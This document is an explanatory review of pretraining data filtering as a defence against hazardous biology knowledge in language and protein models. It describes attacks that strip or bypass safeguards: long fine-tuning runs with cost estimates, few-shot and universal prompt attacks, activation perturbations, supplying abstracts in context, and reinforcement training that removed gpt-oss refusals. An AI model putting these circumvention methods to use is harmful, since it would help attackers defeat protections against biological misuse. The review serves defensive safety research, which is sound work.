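A model may also learn part of a hazardous subject from harmless data. Maiwald and colleagues studied this in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They trained models of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then tested how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the average correlation between predictions and laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196. In the models trained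 without proteins labelled as viral, it still rose by 0.071, about 36% as much, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%.

The same result means that the effect of filtering grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found this trend in language models, one with models of up to five billion parameters. That is encouraging for filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still an open question whether larger models also need more thorough filters.

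Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Earlier studies that filtered toxic and harmful text from the pretraining data sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with biology, but not to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes broad domains of knowledge from narrower behaviours.

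### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers report filtering their pretraining data for safety, but they give few details. OpenAI reports in its *gpt-oss* model card that it filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused the CBRN filters built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card is more general and mentions filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content.

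Anthropic has published its experiment, but Chen and colleagues do not mention whether any released Claude model uses the filter.

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the developers explained precisely what they had filtered, how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that model cards still often leave out how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering used.

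Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Outside researchers can test exclusions this specific. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested models of this type and found that simple linear probes could sometimes extract dual-use signals from their activations despite the filtering.

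The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. To judge that justification, outsiders need to know what the developer removed and how the model compares with an unfiltered version. Developers of large language models have rarely published either.

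## What happens as fine-tuning is extended to 10,000 steps?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they had trained with and without data filtering, for up to 10,000 steps on papers about hazardous biology. A circuit-broken model returned to the level of an unprotected model early in the run. A model pretrained on filtered data also improved, but it was still behind the unprotected model at the end. In other studies, filtered models have fully caught up with unfiltered ones, so the result depends heavily on the attacker's data and on how recovery is measured.

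### The attack

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two passes through the WMDP-Bio forget set, a collection of 24,453 biology papers. Each step used a batch of 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens. They plotted the average score over the course of training for four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. Adding Wikipedia text to the papers did not make the attack stronger, so they left it out.

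The attack is reported to have run for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. With 16 examples per step and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example, 10,000 steps would have processed about 328 million tokens if every example had been full. The lower figure makes sense if some examples were shorter than the limit, and it works out to an average of about 1,900 tokens per example. The reported dataset has 80,000 different examples, so 10,000 steps would cover it twice.

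Even at 10,000 steps, the attack is small compared with pretraining. It uses 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the 550 billion in each model's original training. Each fine-tuning step processes at most 33,000 tokens, while each pretraining step processed about 4.2 million, so the whole attack uses about as many tokens as 73 pretraining steps.

Fine-tuning on the forget set favours the attacker. The set contains sources of the test questions, and O'Brien's team built their filter from it, so the attack trains the model on the kind of text that the filter removes.

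### Where the curves go

Before the attack, CB and CB+LAT had lower multiple-choice scores than the filtered models, but fine-tuning reversed the order. In an EleutherAI blog post about the results, O'Brien and colleagues write that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after "only a minor amount of tampering". The filtered models' scores also rose as they learned from the papers, but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than CB or CB+LAT on both the multiple-choice and cloze tests.

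O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as defences added after pretraining. If that holds for CB and CB+LAT individually, models defended with either had caught up with the unfiltered model before step 1,000. Defences in earlier papers had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. A run of 10,000 steps is 20 times as long as one that defeats a defence in 500. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the experiment because they considered it too expensive and delicate to train, and because it had damaged models' fluency in earlier tests.

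The comparison uses the number of steps after which the knowledge came back for the older defences, but the number after which the researchers stopped fine-tuning for filtering. The true ratio could therefore be larger, provided that both are held to the same standard of resistance.

O'Brien and colleagues use a generous standard, counting filtering as tamper-resistant if the score stays below the unfiltered model's baseline after the attack. On the robust multiple-choice questions, that baseline was 43% and the filtered models started 8 to 9 points below it, so a model that regained seven points would still pass. A developer who wanted scores to stay close to guessing would be less satisfied, since the filtered models were already about 10 points above guessing before the attack. The cloze test shows more clearly what the models learned during the attack, because they started at or near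 the level of guessing.

Maiwald and colleagues summarise the experiment differently, as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. The original account doesn't support this reading, because the filtered models had not fully recovered when the attack ended. The experiment doesn't show whether further fine-tuning would close the gap.

Averaging the four runs also makes the attack look weaker than it might be in practice. An attacker would keep only the most successful run, and Che and colleagues likewise reported the best attack on each model in their benchmark.

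### How much room the tests leave

The unfiltered model contains little knowledge of the subject to begin with, so the curves can vary only within a narrow range. It scores 43% on the robust questions, 18 points above guessing, and 36% on the cloze test, 11 points above guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size with much more training, which scored 40 points above guessing on the robust questions and 21 points above on the cloze test.

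Filtering could withstand fine-tuning better or worse in a stronger model. The unfiltered version would perform better, so the filtered version would have more to learn to match it. But a model that knows more ordinary biology might also learn more from each hazardous paper, because it already understands most of the terms and methods. O'Brien's team trained models of only one size, so they could not measure which effect is larger.

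The small range also makes it hard to tell when a model has caught up, because the standard error of 1.6 points is a fifth of an 8-point gap.

Both tests measure factual knowledge by asking a model to choose between four answers. Fine-tuning on thousands of biology papers could raise the score by improving the model's knowledge, its ability to rule out implausible answers, or both. The models also have no chat training, so an attacker who wanted a useful assistant would have to add it. None of the curves measure how well that assistant would work.

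### Harmless text is enough to undo circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with the same settings but replaced the hazardous papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. CB and CB+LAT rapidly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

General encyclopedia articles teach a model very little of what WMDP-Bio tests, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge in their weights. The same experiment is good evidence that the filtered models lack this knowledge, because if filtering had only suppressed it, long training on unrelated text would probably have restored at least part of it.

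Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had been a fairly weak attack in the benchmark by Che and colleagues, who had also used that text as their retain set. Their fine-tuning attacks were much shorter. One possible explanation, which neither team tested directly, is that longer training lets the weights drift further from the values that keep the activations rerouted, because nothing in ordinary fine-tuning holds them there.

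The finding also matters outside deliberate attacks. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and a company that did this with a circuit-broken model could remove the safeguard without noticing. It might then share the altered model with others.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering largely defends against attackers who have almost no hazardous text, but the only harmless text they tested was WikiText. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, a single step of fine-tuning on ordinary biology papers restored more than half of the suppressed knowledge for most defences. Such papers can't restore knowledge that a filtered model never had, but they could teach it related biology. The WikiText result doesn't show how much that would raise the model's score.

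### How large was the attack by earlier standards?

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with attempts to recover dual-use biology knowledge in ten earlier papers. The two largest earlier attacks were by TAR's developers and by Qi and colleagues, who examined TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The table gives the maximum values for seven of the eleven papers. The last column, steps multiplied by batch size, is an upper limit because a paper's largest batch and longest run may come from different experiments.

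| Attack by | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| TAR's developers | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

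O'Brien's attack is the largest by number of different examples, steps and total examples processed. It ran for 10 times as many steps as the attack by Qi and colleagues and 20 times as many as the one by TAR's developers. But it processed only 2.5 times as many examples as either, because its batches were smaller.

The table shows how long researchers kept training, which can be much longer than an attack needed to succeed. According to O'Brien's team, some runs by Qi and colleagues continued well after the defence had failed. An entry of 1,000 steps therefore doesn't mean a safeguard lasted that long.

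### What would the attack cost?

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount of fine-tuning, because anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

Their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 data-centre processors, or 34 processor-hours. This total seems to cover all four runs. Pretraining one of the models on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 processor-hours, so at the same speed a run of 305 million tokens would take between 8 and 9 processor-hours, about a quarter of the total. Maiwald and colleagues also interpret the total this way. They allow about 10 processor-hours for a run that changes all the weights, which they estimate would cost $50 at $5 an hour. Pretraining requires about 1,800 times as much computation, so fine-tuning someone else's model remains very attractive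 even when the safeguard resists it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text is the more serious obstacle. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions. O'Brien's team infer from this that collecting comparable texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They expect hazardous material to be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP.

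The $200,000 figure is only a rough guide. It covered all of WMDP, including the cybersecurity material and the expert-written questions, which an attacker would not need. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, so the main expense is working out which ones to choose. O'Brien's team acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the effect of training on it.

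A later experiment with the strong-filter model suggests that some of the text matters far more than the rest. *Bergson* (2026) presents software that estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned the strong-filter model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the forget set, and estimated each token's effect on its answers to the robust questions. They then repeated the training without the most influential 10% of tokens. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

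An attacker with well-chosen text might therefore need far fewer than 305 million tokens. However, the researchers used the test questions to find the influential tokens, and an attacker would have no equivalent set of questions for a real weapons project. The experiment also measures what the model loses without those tokens, not whether they would be enough alone.

### Filtered models that caught up

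In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could restore abilities that filtering had removed from protein language models, for about $80 of processor time. Wei and colleagues had already raised doubts about filtering in biology models such as Evo 2. But Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare with, so researchers could not tell how much of the lost ability an attack had restored. Maiwald's team made that comparison possible by training filtered and unfiltered models of the same sizes.

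Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 viral protein sequences that they had kept out of pretraining. The attack lasted 5,000 steps, half as many as O'Brien's. Each step used 262,144 tokens, for a total of 1.31 billion, more than four times O'Brien's total. They counted an ability as recovered at the first checkpoint where the filtered model did at least as well as the unfiltered one.

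Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins cost the most. This model has three billion parameters, and the work took 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring its predictions of the effects of mutations would cost about $16 to $23 at the same rate. The models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but in the 650-million-parameter model the loss was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed.

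The cost rose with model size. For the 650-million-parameter model, restoring the ability to predict amino acids cost about $14 or $15 in computation. Larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and that gap had the stronger effect. Maiwald's team note that if the trend continued, the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models.

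The largest model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to catch up at predicting amino acids. If the researchers had stopped at 305 million tokens, as O'Brien's team did, it would still have been behind. The two studies may therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and the 6.9-billion-parameter text model might also have caught up if the attack had been longer.

Attackers may find text harder, though. Public databases label protein sequences by the organism they come from, so anyone can reassemble almost exactly what a developer left out, but hazardous paragraphs in scientific papers have no such labels. Maiwald's team did not include the cost of finding data, and they caution that this choice may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. Their attack also trained the models directly to predict hidden amino acids, while O'Brien's models trained on papers and then had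 to answer questions about facts.

Controlling the data would not stop every attack on a protein model either. When Maiwald's team fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the model closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind it.

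Filtered text models can catch up far sooner by some measures. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, leaving out documents that made up the most medical 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, equivalent to three steps of O'Brien's attack. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), strictly filtered models also reached the baseline loss on the removed subject under adversarial fine-tuning.

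The table compares the three main results.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Did it match the unfiltered model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, text | 305 million | 0.055% | No, on biology questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.42% | Yes, at predicting viral proteins |
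| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, text | 0.1 million | 0.0005% | Yes, at predicting medical papers |

Much of the 3,000-fold difference between the two text experiments probably comes from how they measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common vocabulary, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a particular virus it has to learn the relevant fact. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate and schedule that reached their target with the fewest tokens. Even so, their result is a reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

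The effect of model size differed between the two studies that varied it. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly with size, from 130,000 for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest, while in the other study, on protein models, it rose steeply.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, it assumed a much richer attacker, with technical expertise, a good reinforcement learning system and a computing budget of, for example, over a million dollars. It did not publish the number of steps or examples, so the attack can't be placed in the table of earlier attacks.

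OpenAI had filtered the larger gpt-oss model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. For the attack, OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained it on biology tasks, including WMDP questions, while allowing it to search the web.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the attack did not bring the model to "High" capability, the level at which it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

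This result is weak evidence of how well the filter resisted the attack, because OpenAI had no unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. The closest substitute was o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, they performed similarly on biology, so halving the data had apparently made little difference. A model can still learn a great deal from the remaining half, so halving the data is a much weaker intervention than removing nearly every document on a subject.

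OpenAI suggests that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. Another explanation is that the filtering left few gaps in the model's knowledge for such text to fill. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the web browser, which lets the model look up facts missing from its weights.

OpenAI did not try putting back the documents its filter had removed. It lists this as a possible way to strengthen the attack, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. O'Brien's team tested a version of that attack by training their filtered models on the forget set, but those models had far less knowledge than gpt-oss.

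## What is gained by combining data filtering with circuit breaking?

Circuit breaking makes a model trained on filtered data clearly more resistant to few-shot prompting and to perturbed activations. It also stops the model from making good use of hazardous text that a user puts in the prompt, which filtering can't do. But it adds little resistance to fine-tuning, and an attacker who both fine-tunes the model and gives it the relevant text defeats both defences.

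*Defence in depth* is safety engineers' term for using several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one covers the weaknesses of another. Data filtering and circuit breaking (CB) have different weaknesses. Filtering keeps most hazardous knowledge out of the weights, but the model can still reason about hazardous text in its input. CB disrupts the model's processing of such text but leaves the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues applied CB, with and without latent adversarial training (LAT), to their weak-filter and strong-filter models, producing four combined models to test.

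### Scores before any attack

The percentages below come from EleutherAI's list of released models. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday situation.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, CB | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| Unfiltered, CB+LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 54.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
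| Weak filter, CB | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Weak filter, CB+LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Strong filter, CB | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 48.0 |
| Strong filter, CB+LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Filtering alone left both filtered models 9 or 10 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions, and adding CB brought them down to chance. But CB+LAT brought even the unfiltered model close to chance on both biology tests. Filtering the data as well made no measurable difference, so any benefit it adds to CB+LAT would have to appear under attack.

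O'Brien and colleagues say the combined models perform comparably to the filtered models on other tests. That is fair for CB+LAT, which lowered the MMLU score by about one point. Plain CB lowered the strong-filter model's scores by 3.8 points on MMLU and 7.9 on HellaSwag, which is unrelated to biology. With only one model of each kind, it is hard to know whether LAT protects general ability or this CB run just went badly.

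### Prompts, perturbed activations and fine-tuning

The researchers ran four kinds of attack on the combined models and plotted the results without printing exact values, so the table gives only the direction of each result. These charts compare filtered models with and without CB, so they show what CB adds to filtering more clearly than what filtering adds to CB.

| Attack | Filtering alone against CB methods alone | What CB methods add to filtering |
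|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | CB methods resist better | Clear gain |
| Universal prompt attack | Filtering resists better on average | Little change |
| Perturbed activations | CB+LAT resists better on multiple choice, filtering on cloze | Clear gain |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous papers | Filtering resists much better | Slight gain at most |

The few-shot prompting attack put 16 biology questions and their answers in the prompt. These examples can show a filtered model how to handle such questions, even though they contain few of the facts it lacks. CB probably helps because the examples are hazardous text. A circuit-broken model starts rerouting its activations as soon as it processes them, so a longer list of examples may trigger the defence more strongly.

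The universal prompt attack searches for one string of characters that improves the model's answers to many questions. O'Brien and colleagues optimised the string on 32 questions and then added it to the start of other questions. The search requires the model's output probabilities, which an attacker can easily get from an open-weight model. Such a string can help draw out knowledge already in the model but can't add much knowledge of biology, which may be why filtering did better than CB here.

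The activation attack adds the same perturbation to the model's activations for every question, at five layers spread through the network. The researchers again used 32 questions to find the perturbation. On multiple choice, this was the only tampering attack against which the filtered models were not the most resistant. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how well it worked. They suspect that the perturbation brought out general tricks for picking the right option, because the attack failed on the cloze test, where the model can't see the options. CB+LAT had an advantage here because it had trained against perturbed activations, although the perturbations in training were limited in size and those in this attack were not.

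Resistance to perturbed activations has limited value for an open-weight model, because anyone who can alter the activations can also alter the weights. Resistance to few-shot prompting is more useful because it protects against people who download a model and run it unmodified, many of whom may not know how to fine-tune.

Fine-tuning is the most important attack on open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues report only that circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements" against it, visible on the cloze test. In their list of released models, they describe the combination of the strong filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training as having state-of-the-art tamper resistance. Both statements can be true, but nearly all of that resistance comes from the filter.

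The small gain makes sense given how each defence fails. Suppose fine-tuning removes CB from an unfiltered model in 500 steps, and a filtered model needs 12,000 steps to learn the missing biology. The combined model would not necessarily last 12,500 steps, because training on the hazardous papers undoes the rerouting and teaches the biology at the same time. Once the rerouting is gone, what remains is an ordinary filtered model that has already trained on the biology for 500 steps. CB could delay the learning a little while it lasts, which would fit the slight improvement on the cloze test.

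The researchers tested the combined models only against fine-tuning on hazardous papers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking in an unfiltered model but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, so a combined model would probably lose its circuit breaking and keep the benefit of the filter.

### Giving the model the text

A filtered model may lack a fact, but a user can paste in a paper that contains it or connect the model to a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted each question to have one correct answer, which an expert would know without reading the abstract. A non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

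The model answered every question in two versions. In the *closed-book* version, the prompt contained only the question and the four options, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the *open-book* version, the prompt also contained the abstract.

The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them, because they had still learned to read scientific English from the documents that the filters left in. Filtered models with CB or CB+LAT resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. CB acts on the activations that hazardous text produces, so it matters little whether the information comes from the user or from training.

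With the abstracts, the filtered models still scored slightly below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best answers draw on both the prompt and the model's own knowledge. Their instructions to Claude support this explanation. They asked for PhD-level questions that required solid background knowledge as well as the paper, which is hard to reconcile with their aim of making the questions trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Some questions therefore probably needed more biology than the abstract contained.

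The test is easier than real use, because the prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading. A real search tool also returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a model that knows little biology may be worse at telling which to trust. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models could therefore be larger in practice.

The test may also favour CB, since the abstracts come from the forget set, the kind of text that CB trains models to reroute. Because all the questions concerned biological threats, the results don't show whether the circuit-broken models could still read harmless biomedical abstracts, such as one about vaccine side effects. A defence that blocked those too would be much less attractive to a hospital.

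### Fine-tuning and the text together

O'Brien and colleagues then both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts. None of the defences they tested, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, resisted this joint attack.

Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking that kept the model from using an abstract in its prompt, and the abstract then supplies the knowledge that filtering had removed. The attacker therefore doesn't have to train the missing biology into the weights, which filtering makes difficult. Putting a fact in the prompt takes a few hundred words. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weak-filter model on 150 million tokens from the documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous, and it still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model.

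Defence in depth works best when the safeguards fail independently. If two safeguards each stop nine attacks in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But an attacker who has the weights can examine the model for as long as they like, work out which safeguards it has and use the right attack on each. Defeating both then takes roughly the combined effort of two fairly easy attacks.

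Fine-tuning on harmless text might be enough to undo the circuit breaking, as it was in the Wikipedia experiments. The attacker would then need hazardous text only for the prompt, not a large collection to train on. O'Brien's team did not report this version of the attack.

O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that an attacker who can search for the hazardous information can also read it themselves, so the model is likely to give them only limited extra help. This reduces the practical importance of these results. The argument is reasonable for a single abstract and a multiple-choice question, but less convincing for a model that can search through thousands of papers, explain unfamiliar terms, combine what it finds and answer follow-up questions. A novice who has the right paper may still not understand it. The argument was stronger for these 6.9-billion-parameter models, which can't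 follow instructions reliably, than it is for the open-weight models of late 2026.

A provider that keeps its weights private could benefit from a filtered model's ability to use information supplied in its context. O'Brien and colleagues propose that such a provider could connect the model to a database of dual-use biology only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, and everyone else would get a model with little knowledge of the subject. Adding CB would prevent the model from making good use of the database for anyone, including trusted users. Filtering alone may therefore be better for some closed models, even though an open-weight model has more to gain from using both.

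### Teaching the model false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model false information about a hazardous subject, which an attacker might have to correct before teaching the truth. Anthropic had reported some success in changing a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents.

The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the forget set in two ways. The weak version had wrong numbers, names and technical terms but would still look plausible to a non-expert. The strong version replaced the hazardous content with jumbled school-level cell biology. For example, a sample passage in the instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as a "mitochondrial virus". The researchers mixed one version or the other into the final training phase of a strong-filter model.

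The false documents seemed to slow the fine-tuning attack slightly on multiple-choice questions. They did not help against any other attack, and often raised the model's scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since false statements can't teach a model true facts. They suspect that the documents made the model more familiar with biological vocabulary, which helped it eliminate wrong options.

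They also blame the way they made the documents. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so one paper's false claims could contradict another's, and the model had no consistent false account to learn. Documents with consistent false claims might work better. But a model trained on them would also give wrong answers to honest users, who may be worse off with a confident error than with a model that lacks the knowledge.

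### Filtering out toxic text

The combination gives different results when the aim is to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) scored pretraining text for harmfulness, using a language model and smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike the biology filters, its filter was meant to remove harmful content while keeping factual knowledge.

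O'Brien and colleagues took two of the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. To these they added circuit breaking (CB), CB with latent adversarial training (CB+LAT), or training on *incompetent answers*, in which the model complies with a harmful request but gets the details wrong. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model complied and how correct and specific the answer was. A higher score means more harmful help.

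The fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 examples and ran for 1,218 steps.

| Model | No attack | Few-shot prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Unfiltered, CB | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unfiltered, CB+LAT | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Unfiltered, incompetent answers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Filtered | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
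| Filtered, CB | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Filtered, CB+LAT | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Filtered, incompetent answers | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Filtering alone stopped the model from complying with plain requests, but it made few-shot prompting more effective and did nothing against fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that CB and CB+LAT were effective. The table supports this for few-shot prompting, where CB+LAT reduced the unfiltered model's score from 0.67 to 0.09. Neither method helped the unfiltered model against fine-tuning.

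Circuit breaking helped the filtered model against fine-tuning, with scores of about 0.4 compared with 0.56 or more for filtering alone. Neither defence had achieved this by itself, so this is the best sign in any of these experiments that combining them can slow fine-tuning. However, the result comes from only one model, which still gave a good deal of harmful help after the attack.

Combining defences could also weaken protection. CB+LAT protected the unfiltered model well against few-shot prompting, but the filtered model still scored 0.70 after the same treatment. O'Brien and colleagues don't explain the difference. Developers therefore have to test the combination, because defences that work separately may not work together.

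Training on incompetent answers raised the score even when no attack was used, from 0.16 to 0.24 for the unfiltered model and from 0 to 0.27 for the filtered one. This is unsurprising, because the training examples taught the models to comply. The researchers also tried a universal prompt attack and an activation attack, but these worked so badly that the undefended, unfiltered model helped less with harmful requests under attack than without one. The zero scores for CB and CB+LAT under these two attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

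### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering gave lasting protection against biology questions but not against harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it, so removing examples of it can make the model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues accept this for general tendencies, which they call *propensities*, but not for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents.

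If no training document contained a fact, the model can only guess it or infer it from what it does know. Complying with a harmful request, however, only requires following instructions, which all chat models learn to do from harmless examples. A filter can't remove that ability without ruining the model. Few-shot prompting would then work by showing the model a pattern of compliance, which it continues. A model that has seen little harmful text may have less reason to refuse to continue the pattern.

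However, this evidence comes from comparing two very different experiments. The biology models had four times as many parameters and no chat training, and the two sets of models faced different tests and attacks. The online name of Maini's filtered model also suggests that its training data included rewritten harmful text and refusals, so filtering may not be the only difference between it and the unfiltered model. A fairer test would filter one version of a dataset for hazardous facts and another for toxic behaviour, then use the same attacks on the models trained on each.

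The hypothesis also combines two properties that don't always go together. Knowledge may be easy to filter because it is precise or because it appears in few documents. The boiling point of water is precise but so widely repeated that it would survive almost any filter, while a tendency that appeared only in a few unusual documents might be easy to remove. If rarity matters more than precision, filtering should work well for specialised virology and badly for hazardous knowledge that is scattered through ordinary textbooks, or that a capable model can work out from them.

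Many real requests also need both, and GPT-4o's grades combined the two. Separating the 250 requests by whether they need specialist facts would be an easy first check. If the hypothesis is right, a filter that removed those facts would lower scores only on the requests that need them. Maini's filter can't test this because it was designed to keep facts.

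## Have other defences lasted longer under fine-tuning?

Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast from a review of earlier work, and their own tests of 21 models support it.

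Most research on such defences measures refusal, or whether the model still declines harmful requests after an attack. Those results aren't interchangeable with tests of suppressed knowledge, because a model that refuses usually still has the knowledge. The scales differ too. StrongREJECT, a common refusal test, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it is to someone making a harmful request, while WMDP-Bio counts correct answers. Researchers have used both kinds of test on TAR, the best-known defence built specifically against fine-tuning.

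### TAR's simulated attacks

Circuit breaking and LAT leave simulated changes to the weights out of their losses. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) puts them in. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist tampering, and train it further with two nested loops:

- In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
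- In the outer loop, it measures how the attacked copy does on hazardous text, then adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less.

If θ stands for the original weights, the procedure solves

min over θ of λ₁ · E[*L*ₐ(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *L*ᵣ(θ).

Here E is the average over the simulated attacks, and *L*ₐ is high when the attacked copy makes confident predictions on hazardous text. The retain loss *L*ᵣ is high when the unattacked model predicts harmless text badly or its activations on that text have changed. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1 and ran 750 outer steps.

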